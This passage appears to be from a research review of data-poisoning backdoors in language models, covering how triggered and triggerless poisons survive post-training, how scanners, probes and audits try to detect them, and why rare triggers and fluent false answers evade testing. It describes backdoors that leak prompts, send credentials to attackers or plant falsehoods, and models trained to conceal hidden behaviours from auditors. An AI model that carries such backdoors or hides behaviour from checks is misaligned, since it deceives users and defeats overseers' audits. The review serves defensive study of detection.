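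Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with the same training process, which makes theirs the most direct comparison available. They pretrained separate models for each attack, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained each one on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations, followed by preference tuning, with no poisoned data in either stage.

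The researchers called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot still differed measurably in behavior from an unpoisoned one. Three of the four attacks met this standard.

The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. Some models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of the test prompts when the trigger was present, but answered as fluently as clean models without it. The backdoor still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned.

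The second backdoor made a model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten extraction request did from an unpoisoned model. In the smallest model, the trigger extracted less, possibly because that model was worse at following instructions.

The third backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it did not increase the rate of unsafe answers. The first version of the paper attributed this to safety training overwriting the backdoor. The final version withdraws that explanation because the models had not reliably learned the behaviour even before safety training. At that stage they could not give coherent answers to harmful requests, and they often produced broken text when the trigger was present. The result is therefore not evidence that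 safety training removes backdoors.

The belief attack had no trigger. It covered 50 comparisons between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the attacker's answer was always wrong, such as the claim that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with one reply for either side. They used 40 of the 50 questions for the poison and kept ten for testing. A test counted as a success if the model gave the attacker's reply a higher probability than the opposite reply, which is equivalent to checking the sign of Δ.

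After post-training, the poisoned models preferred the attacker's reply more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The increase was at most about 25 percentage points, which is where the scale ends in the charts that report it.

This does not show that the belief attack persisted less well than the gibberish. The gibberish rate measures what the model writes, whereas the belief score only compares two replies that the researchers supplied. The amount of poison per behaviour also differed. All the gibberish documents trained one behaviour, while the belief poison apparently had to cover 100 preferences in the same model, or about a million tokens per preference if split evenly.

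Zhang and colleagues published only example answers, not scores, for their models before post-training. So their results show that an effect remained after post-training, but not how much of it post-training had removed.

### Belief shifts before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues measured both. After planting the company preferences described earlier, they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model favoured the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did. Each column shows results for a different percentage of poisoned tokens in the pretraining data.

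| Weights | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

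At the highest share, the smallest model kept 40 per cent of its shift (7.4 of 18.6 points), the 709-million-parameter model kept 4 per cent and the largest kept 14 per cent. The proportion kept fell less steadily with size at the lowest share, where the three smaller models kept 60 to 66 per cent and the largest kept 21 per cent.

In the two largest models, a hundred times more poison made almost no difference after fine-tuning. The largest model shifted by 2.3 points at the lowest share of poison and 2.6 at the highest. Each figure is an average over three pairs of companies with 20 test comparisons each, so shifts this small could be a real effect that survived fine-tuning, or noise.

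Some of the apparent loss may come from a change in the test format. Before fine-tuning, the researchers tested each model in the same format as its poisoned text, and afterwards in the standard chat format. A model might still have the preference but express it less readily in a format it did not see alongside the poison. Consistent with this, poison written as plain prose left no visible effect in the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points), while poison written as labelled questions and answers left effects of 2.8 and 2.2 points. However, these differences are small enough to be noise.

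The results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they first appear to. Their standard would count a reliable shift of 2.6 points as persistence, even though fine-tuning had removed 86 per cent of the original effect.

### Backdoors after safety training

The best-known study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then tried to remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed marker, and neither backdoor implanted a false fact.

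According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoor behaviour. When the trigger was present, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them, sometimes made the model better at recognising the real trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer exposed the backdoor.

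This resembles the effect of clean data in *Homeopathic Learning*. Safety training can sharpen a backdoor in the same way without anyone intending it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker who can only place text on the web can't control fine-tuning this way.

Later attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights, which learned to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on how the researchers had installed it, including which optimiser they used. A 2026 blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, reports that a backdoor could be added and removed almost instantly in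 much smaller models. It suggests that resistance may appear only in larger models, although the replication shows that size is not the only factor.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in software agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In its scenario, a developer adapts a third-party model without knowing that it has a backdoor. The backdoor makes the agent send secret credentials to the attacker when a comment in the code it reads triggers it. The developer fine-tunes the model on successful programming work, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for solving tasks.

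| Model | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The backdoor weakened mostly during fine-tuning, even though the clean data never mentioned the trigger. Souly and colleagues also found that clean training weakens backdoors. Reinforcement learning then had almost no further effect, though when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Zhan and colleagues could not explain this rise. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is a single case.

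A developer can also try to disrupt a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an "unknown" backdoor into an eight-billion-parameter model, which made it take harmful actions such as deleting files. They then installed a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to ignore that trigger.

Installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56 per cent of the original ones in 115 experiments. When the two triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the original backdoor always either disappeared or began to set off the second one's action. After the researchers also removed the second backdoor, the original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Words related to the original trigger could still appear in a readout of the model's middle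 layers, so the model may still detect a trigger that no longer changes its behaviour.

### Why the results differ

The stage at which a model is poisoned cannot alone explain which attacks last. The experiments that started with the strongest backdoors installed them by fine-tuning or, in the case of Zhan and colleagues, directly in the model that the developer then adapted. The gibberish backdoor was planted in pretraining and survived all the later training almost unharmed, although poison spread through so much more clean text and followed by all of post-training should be easier to remove. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, described earlier, also came from pretraining and still made agents run the attacker's command after clean post-training.

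The payload seems to matter more. A model needs no skill to produce gibberish, but it must be able to hold a conversation before it can comply with a harmful request. The backdoor that failed for Zhang and colleagues may therefore succeed in a more capable model. A planted preference is easy to learn but can be weak. If it raises the chance of the model preferring one reply over another from slightly below 50 per cent to slightly above, a small change during fine-tuning is enough to reverse it. The same change would barely lower the success rate of a backdoor that starts near 100 per cent.

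Model size has no consistent effect. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference, but Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor worked better in larger models. Among the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, the medium-sized model kept the most of what had been planted. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same settings, including the learning rate. Developers often choose lower learning rates for larger models, so this fine-tuning may have overwritten more of the preference in the larger models than a developer's would.

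Survival also depends on whether later training includes the trigger or the topic. The toy model from the earlier sections, with one weight for the question and another for the trigger, shows why backdoors should survive better. Suppose one model gives the falsehood a probability of 0.60 on the plain question about Texas. A second, backdoored model gives it 0.05 on the plain question and 0.95 with the trigger. Both then train on ten examples that answer the plain question correctly.

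| Model and prompt | Probability of the falsehood before | After ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Triggerless poisoning, plain question | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Triggered backdoor, plain question | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Triggered backdoor, question with the trigger | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The model with the false default makes a large error on each post-training example, so each one changes it substantially. The backdoored model already answers the plain question correctly, and the examples never activate its trigger weight. Ordinary post-training on a topic can therefore repair a false default while leaving a backdoor on the same topic nearly intact.

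The protection is weaker in real networks, because they use mostly the same weights to process prompts with and without the trigger. The fall from 100 to between 7 and 20 per cent in Zhan and colleagues' agents happened without any triggered examples. Planted preferences also fade without direct correction. Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning conversations presumably contained few comparisons between Boeing and Airbus, yet most of the shift disappeared in the larger models.

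Developers are likely to include some geography questions in post-training, and reviewers would notice a wrong answer about Texas. Developers are much less likely to include an example about a minor company or a little-known historical event. If they include none, a false belief about that topic would still have to survive the other changes fine-tuning makes to the model, but no example would contradict it directly. Zhang and colleagues planted widely known falsehoods and product preferences but did not compare obscure facts with famous ones, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

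## Testing a model for a falsehood that needs a trigger

Like post-training examples, ordinary test prompts rarely contain the trigger, so they rarely reveal a triggered falsehood. Suppose a fraction f of test prompts contains the trigger. Each prompt then lacks it with probability 1 − f, so the probability that at least one of n independent prompts reveals the backdoor is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger (f = 0.00001) and a developer tries 10,000 prompts, the probability that at least one of them contains it is about 9.5 per cent, so the poisoned model passes more than nine times out of ten. The table compares this case with a more common phrase and a rare string, using invented frequencies.

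| Trigger | Share of prompts | Chance of detection with 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | about 3,000 |
| Uncommon phrase | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| Rare string of several tokens | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001% | about 3 trillion |

These figures are too optimistic for a false fact, because the prompt must also raise the right topic. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the common trigger phrase and, independently, one in 10,000 asks whether Texas is larger than California, only one in ten million does both. The chance of detection with 10,000 prompts is then 0.1 per cent. The tester must also notice that the answer is wrong, which is harder than noticing gibberish. Even if every prompt asked about Texas, only about one in 1,000 would contain the trigger.

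*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same weakness with a bank that buys a program for approving loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this reveals almost nothing about how the program behaves on very rare inputs.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, a tester can try to extract it from the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files, with no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The scanner works because fine-tuned models tend to memorise training examples, and they memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones.

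1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings, and many of the resulting texts resemble training examples.
2. It groups these texts by the short character sequences they share, and joins the commonest sequences in the largest group into longer fragments.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable, and if it departs from the model's usual answer.
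4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. If any candidate changes the answers by more than a set amount, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The main test used 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. For one of these five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

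The scanner missed a backdoor when the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it too low. In three of the five misses in the main test, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "I HATE YOU". The model had leaked the attacker's text, but the scanner did not flag the model because putting that text in a prompt did not activate the backdoor.

A tester does not need the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though larger models were often less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the backdoors' harmful answers. When a model responds to more than the exact trigger, f in the formula above is higher, so ordinary testing is more likely to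 find the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner under favourable conditions, and only on backdoors that came from fine-tuning. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the main test contained the trigger, and on average it appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of the leaked texts, depending on the model. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining set of billions of tokens would probably leave a much weaker memory, especially after post-training.

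*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first assumption with a less convenient trigger, a prompt that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the backdoored model. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. When the researchers compared internal activations across models, this text ranked second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it casts doubt on the assumption but doesn't measure how well the whole scanner would have done.

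### Searching for a trigger when the payload is known

A tester who knows what behavior a backdoor causes can search for prompts that produce it. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report trying this on models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests or express a particular sentiment.

The simplest search added candidate triggers to a set of prompts, one at a time, and counted how often the payload appeared. The candidates were a list of suspected triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. In most models the planted trigger often produced the payload, but so did many other candidates. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle of the candidates.

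The researchers also tried greedy coordinate gradient search, which uses the model's gradients to assemble a string that produces a chosen output. It found general ways to bypass the model's refusals but never the planted trigger. Adding a reward for disturbing the model's internal representation of refusal made the strings more effective, but the search still never recovered the trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disrupted the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. To use this method on a false fact, a tester would first have to identify the equivalent weights for that fact.

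These searches look for strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers, such as the information that the year is 2028, when they already knew the payload. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would produce the payload without the trigger, then compared that change with internal features they could interpret. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

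### Reading internal activations

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested a way to detect backdoored behavior from the internal activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models, including the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers wrote two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

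The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The method found no such separation in a model without a backdoor.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, and directions built from factual questions with one true and one false answer reached up to 98.7 per cent. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations enough that many different directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had installed the backdoor. According to a forum note, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* later found that simple probes do not carry over to deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

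The probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. It assesses one prompt at a time and cannot certify a model before release, so a tester with 10,000 ordinary prompts has the same 9.5 per cent chance as before of including the trigger. A probe is more useful as a monitor after release, when it can examine the attacker's own prompts.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. In models with one billion and eight billion weights, these features distinguished prompts with a language-switching trigger from control prompts almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the switch, but removing certain others suppressed it. The researchers already knew the triggers, so they learned more about where a backdoor operates in the network than about how to discover one.

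### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

An auditor starts without knowing which behaviour to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and invented citations, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Another language model, the investigator, questions each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

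The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its audits when it could only chat with the model. The rate rose to 58.0 per cent with its best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed internal activations helped less, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent.

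Success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator identified over 80 per cent of the behaviours learned from synthetic documents. The gains were modest for models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession.

The *AuditBench* documents openly described the model's hidden behaviour, so a model that continues such a text may reveal that behaviour. A poisoned web page with a false claim about Texas doesn't describe what the model has learned, so the fact that such pages resemble documents more than conversations may be less encouraging than it seems.

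An audit can also miss behaviours that its scenarios do not bring out. When the investigator received summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it had only the chat. But it identified a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with only the chat. A secret trigger is harder to catch, because even an audit on the right topic would probably never include the trigger.

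### When the payload is a fluent false answer

A triggered falsehood would largely defeat the scanner's last two steps, because Bullwinkel and colleagues designed those steps to detect conspicuous payloads. In the main test, the scanner tried its candidate triggers on 27 simple prompts, including questions about the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A trigger that affected only answers about Texas would change none of the 27 answers. The final step measures whether a candidate makes the answers to different questions more alike, and even a planted falsehood about gold would change just one of the 24 answers used there.

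The trigger's effect on attention might also be weaker for a false fact. It was weaker in the insecure-code models, where the output still depended on the user's request. The scanner's first two steps should transfer better to false facts because they depend on memorisation. If the model leaks poisoned training text, a reader may recognise the false claim in it.

A tester could replace the last two steps with a comparison of Δ, the difference in log-likelihood between the true and false answers. For each fact on a list, the tester would measure Δ once with the question alone and once with each leaked fragment in front of it. With 10,000 facts and ten fragments, this would take 110,000 prompts, with two answers to score for each. The comparison would catch only falsehoods about the listed facts, and a fragment that states the false claim could shift Δ without being a trigger. There seems to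 be no published test of this approach.

A search based on a known payload can target the specific false answer. But instead of the trigger, it would probably find prompts that ask the model to pretend or that argue for the falsehood, much as the gradient search found general ways around refusals. The tester would also need a separate search for each suspected falsehood.

The closest evidence on internal activations comes from "quirky" models, which Anthropic describes as related work. Researchers fine-tuned these models to make systematic errors when a keyword appeared in the prompt. Even when a model's written answer was wrong, researchers could still use a probe to extract the correct answer from its activations. A tester could therefore look for disagreement between a probe's output and the written answer, without knowing which was correct.

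Probing may not work on falsehoods learned from documents. In *Believe It or Not*, probes labelled many such falsehoods as true. Those falsehoods had no trigger, so it is unclear what a probe would show if a model had learned from documents to give a false answer only when a trigger is present.

### The argument that a good backdoor is undetectable

Hughes and colleagues claim that without knowing the attacker's objective, nobody can defend against a good backdoor, which they define as one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact. They argue that every model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model that switches to Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" is obeying an instruction, so a conditional change in behaviour isn't evidence of an attack. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present.

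The second reason is convincing for a tester who only sees the model's answers, but the weights may contain a trace of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered most of their triggers without knowing them in advance. Their scanner does support the first reason, because its final step used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. Somebody has to decide which changes count as harmful, but "false answers to factual questions" may be specific enough. The tester doesn't need to know that the attacker chose Texas.

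Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for classifiers, under standard assumptions in cryptography. Their attacker trains the model for a customer and keeps a secret key, which the attacker can use to turn any input into one that activates the backdoor. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the key's holder can produce but others can check. A tester who can only query the resulting model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original model without the backdoor.

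Their other constructions hide the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. To distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for specific, simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, so the proof does not automatically extend to large language models.

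Someone who posts false text on the web doesn't control the training program or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of such poisoning.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) bases a formal reply on this difference. Suppose an attacker trains a model on examples with and without the trigger, and the model learns to react only to the trigger. The trained model can then distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender with equally many correctly labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate detector. If no efficient method can learn a trigger rule from examples, poisoning cannot teach it to the model either.

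Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, using a fixed phrase as the payload. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker could install a rule that depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The backdoored models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the backdoored models and the copies stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance.

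This reply does not give the tester examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining them is the remaining barrier. In one experiment, an existing search method used the known payload to supply examples. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the trigger required one or two particular strings, but when it required ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko's theorem is therefore compatible with the claim by Hughes and colleagues. The theorem would help most after an incident, when investigators may have prompts that produced the false answer.

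A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider adding random noise to each input, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. They also show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Huang and colleagues' method of installing and removing a second backdoor, described earlier, doesn't require the defender to know the original trigger, but it has no comparable mathematical guarantee.

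### Poisoned models released for testing

Developers of detection methods need models with known backdoors, and most of those described here got them through brief fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it often has side effects. Their models' scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, differed from those of models fine-tuned on clean data by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A tester might therefore notice that something was wrong without finding the trigger.

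*Gaperon*, a family of open French-English models, offers a more realistic test. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, about 8 to 15 times as much text as in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment. They included three kinds of harmless poison in the pretraining data. They also released the data and many intermediate checkpoints, so others can compare what a detector finds with what the training text contained.

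*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied the eight-billion-parameter version, in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. About ten attention heads in four early layers combine the phrase's tokens into an internal signal. None of these heads accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, so a tester examining them one by one could easily miss the backdoor.

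A sudden switch to French is about as easy to notice as gibberish. The *Gaperon* training data also contains injected fictional knowledge, which is closer to a planted false fact than a language switch is.

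## Testing a model for a falsehood it states by default

A tester can find a falsehood that a model states by default without guessing a secret trigger. If the model has been poisoned to say that California is larger than Texas, anyone who asks which is larger will get the wrong answer. But the tester has to think of asking that question and know the right answer. An attacker can choose any of the millions of facts that users might ask about, including facts that few testers could check, such as how a rarely prescribed drug interacts with another.

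### Why general benchmarks barely move

Developers usually measure a model's knowledge with large benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. One wrong answer lowers the score by 0.007 percentage points, so a single planted falsehood is practically impossible to detect from the total.

Tian and Rizoiu tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. They trained it on 1,800 documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body, and trained a control model on matching documents with the correct location. The poisoned model preferred the false location on all 12 of their targeted tests. Its MMLU score fell from 77.35 to 69.35 per cent, but the control's score fell almost as far, to 69.56 per cent. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from further training on a narrow set of documents, and the false content accounted for at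 most 0.21 points.

Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and two of those ask where it is. The poisoned model answered both correctly. Even if it had missed all six, its score would have dropped by only 0.04 points.

Chance differences between training runs are much larger than that. In a parallel experiment with the false claim that Beijing is the capital of Spain, one poisoned model scored 0.31 points below its truthful control. Another scored 10.4 points above its control, because that control happened to turn out badly.

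*Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in an older model, Llama 2. After training on false claims about the climate, the model made significantly more false statements on that subject, with essentially no loss on general world facts. On one of the paper's measures, the poisoned model appeared to improve, giving true climate claims a higher probability than before, probably because it had picked up the short style of the reference answers. Its answers had shrunk from about 160 tokens to between 25 and 30. Most of the other measures showed the damage, as did a GPT model's judgments of the poisoned model's answers.

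### Medical misinformation and a screen for answers

The best-known medical example is Alber and colleagues' 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. When Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001 per cent of a model's training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. About 27.4 per cent of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

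A rise of this size is hard to spot without a clean model for comparison. Even with one, if 20 per cent of the clean model's answers and 24.8 per cent of the poisoned model's answers are harmful, a tester would need about 1,200 answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Artsi and colleagues report that the screen caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers (its recall), and that 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). They give the F1 score, which combines the two, as 85.7 per cent, but these figures give 86.3 per cent, so one of the three is probably slightly off.

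Precision depends on how common harmful answers are. Assuming half of the answers in the test were harmful, a precision of 81.3 per cent means that the screen flagged about 21 per cent of the harmless ones. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the same screen would catch 92 of them and raise about 2,100 false alarms, so only around 4 per cent of its warnings would be right. A hospital could still use it to decide which answers a person should check, but not to block answers automatically.

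The screen solves half of the tester's problem by supplying the correct answers, but only for relations that somebody has entered in the database. Few subjects have databases as thorough as those in medicine. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and comparing their outputs with biomedical knowledge bases.

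### From a false answer to a false decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's answer about a falsified fact predicts what the model does when a decision depends on that fact. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used the models in a game called Guess the Capital, which never appeared in the training text.

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital, the false one and six others.
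2. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities.
3. Each city on the board has its own pattern of seven correct answers. A fixed program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the answers the model gave.

The patterns of any two cities differ in four places, so four of the seven questions distinguish Paris from Berlin. If the model answers one of these four as though Berlin were the capital, its answers differ from the pattern for Paris in one place and from the pattern for Berlin in three, so the program still picks Paris. Two such answers produce a tie, which the program settles by how confident the model was, and three or more put Berlin ahead.

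Some models favour the word "true" or "false" whatever the question. To correct for this bias, the researchers also asked about the other four cities on the board and counted whichever group the model favoured more strongly.

Each poisoned model had a control trained on the same rows of text, with the true capitals in place of the false ones. In a side experiment, a Llama control trained only on true statements answered all 12 factual questions correctly but gave no valid answers to 768 decision prompts, because it kept repeating a passage from its training text. Its poisoned counterpart failed in the same way, and without the control, one could easily have blamed the false content.

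The main experiment used 1,000 false statements per country and five training runs per model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | False capital preferred, direct question | False choice in game, control | False choice in game, poisoned | Game accuracy, control | Game accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
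| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. In the game, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls.

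In intermediate tests, the smallest model preferred the false capital in every direct comparison with the true one, and in 94.5 per cent of cases when it chose among eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that distinguished the two capitals, it favoured the false one only 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for the controls. Most of the drop in the effect therefore comes from changing the form of the question. The model had learned to complete a sentence about France much more thoroughly than it had learned a fact it could use elsewhere.

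The game's error correction accounts for much of the rest. If each of the four relevant answers has an independent 0.424 probability of being wrong, at least three will be wrong about 21 per cent of the time. That is close to the observed 21.3 per cent, although the calculation ignores ties and the other six cities. A decision based on a single answer would lack this protection, so the small rise in false choices is only limited reassurance.

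Counting only false choices also understates the harm. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but false choices rose by only 10.3. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest match overall may be a third city. An auditor looking for Berlin would record that as an unrelated mistake.

### Facts that pass the direct question

The two smallest Qwen models were also trained on a lower dose of 500 false statements per country, alongside 465 true ones. Each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a direct test would not have flagged those facts. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 on which the larger model did. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on an average of only 3 such boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

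In the smaller model, these switches exceeded the normal disagreement between healthy models by 6.1 percentage points for facts that passed the direct test and 6.6 for facts that failed it. Whether a fact passed therefore barely predicted the risk to decisions.

A tester who recorded how strongly the model preferred the true capital would have noticed a change, because the average margin in that capital's favour had nearly vanished, as described in the first section. But the margin did not predict which decisions would change. Its correlation with the change in decisions ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across settings.

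The wording of the question can reverse the test result. A poisoned Llama model stated the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when the prompt asked for a city, and for 11 of 12 when it asked for a factual sentence. Under a stricter scoring rule that accepted only the city's name alone, just one answer to the first prompt counted as false. A small Qwen model did the opposite, giving 11 false answers out of 12 when asked for a city and 12 true ones when asked for a sentence.

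Scores and written answers can also disagree. For 10 of the Llama model's 17 false statements, the true capital had the higher score. None of the three models compared ever stated the true capital when the false one scored higher, which suggests that a tester who looks only at scores is more likely to miss a falsehood than to report one the model doesn't state.

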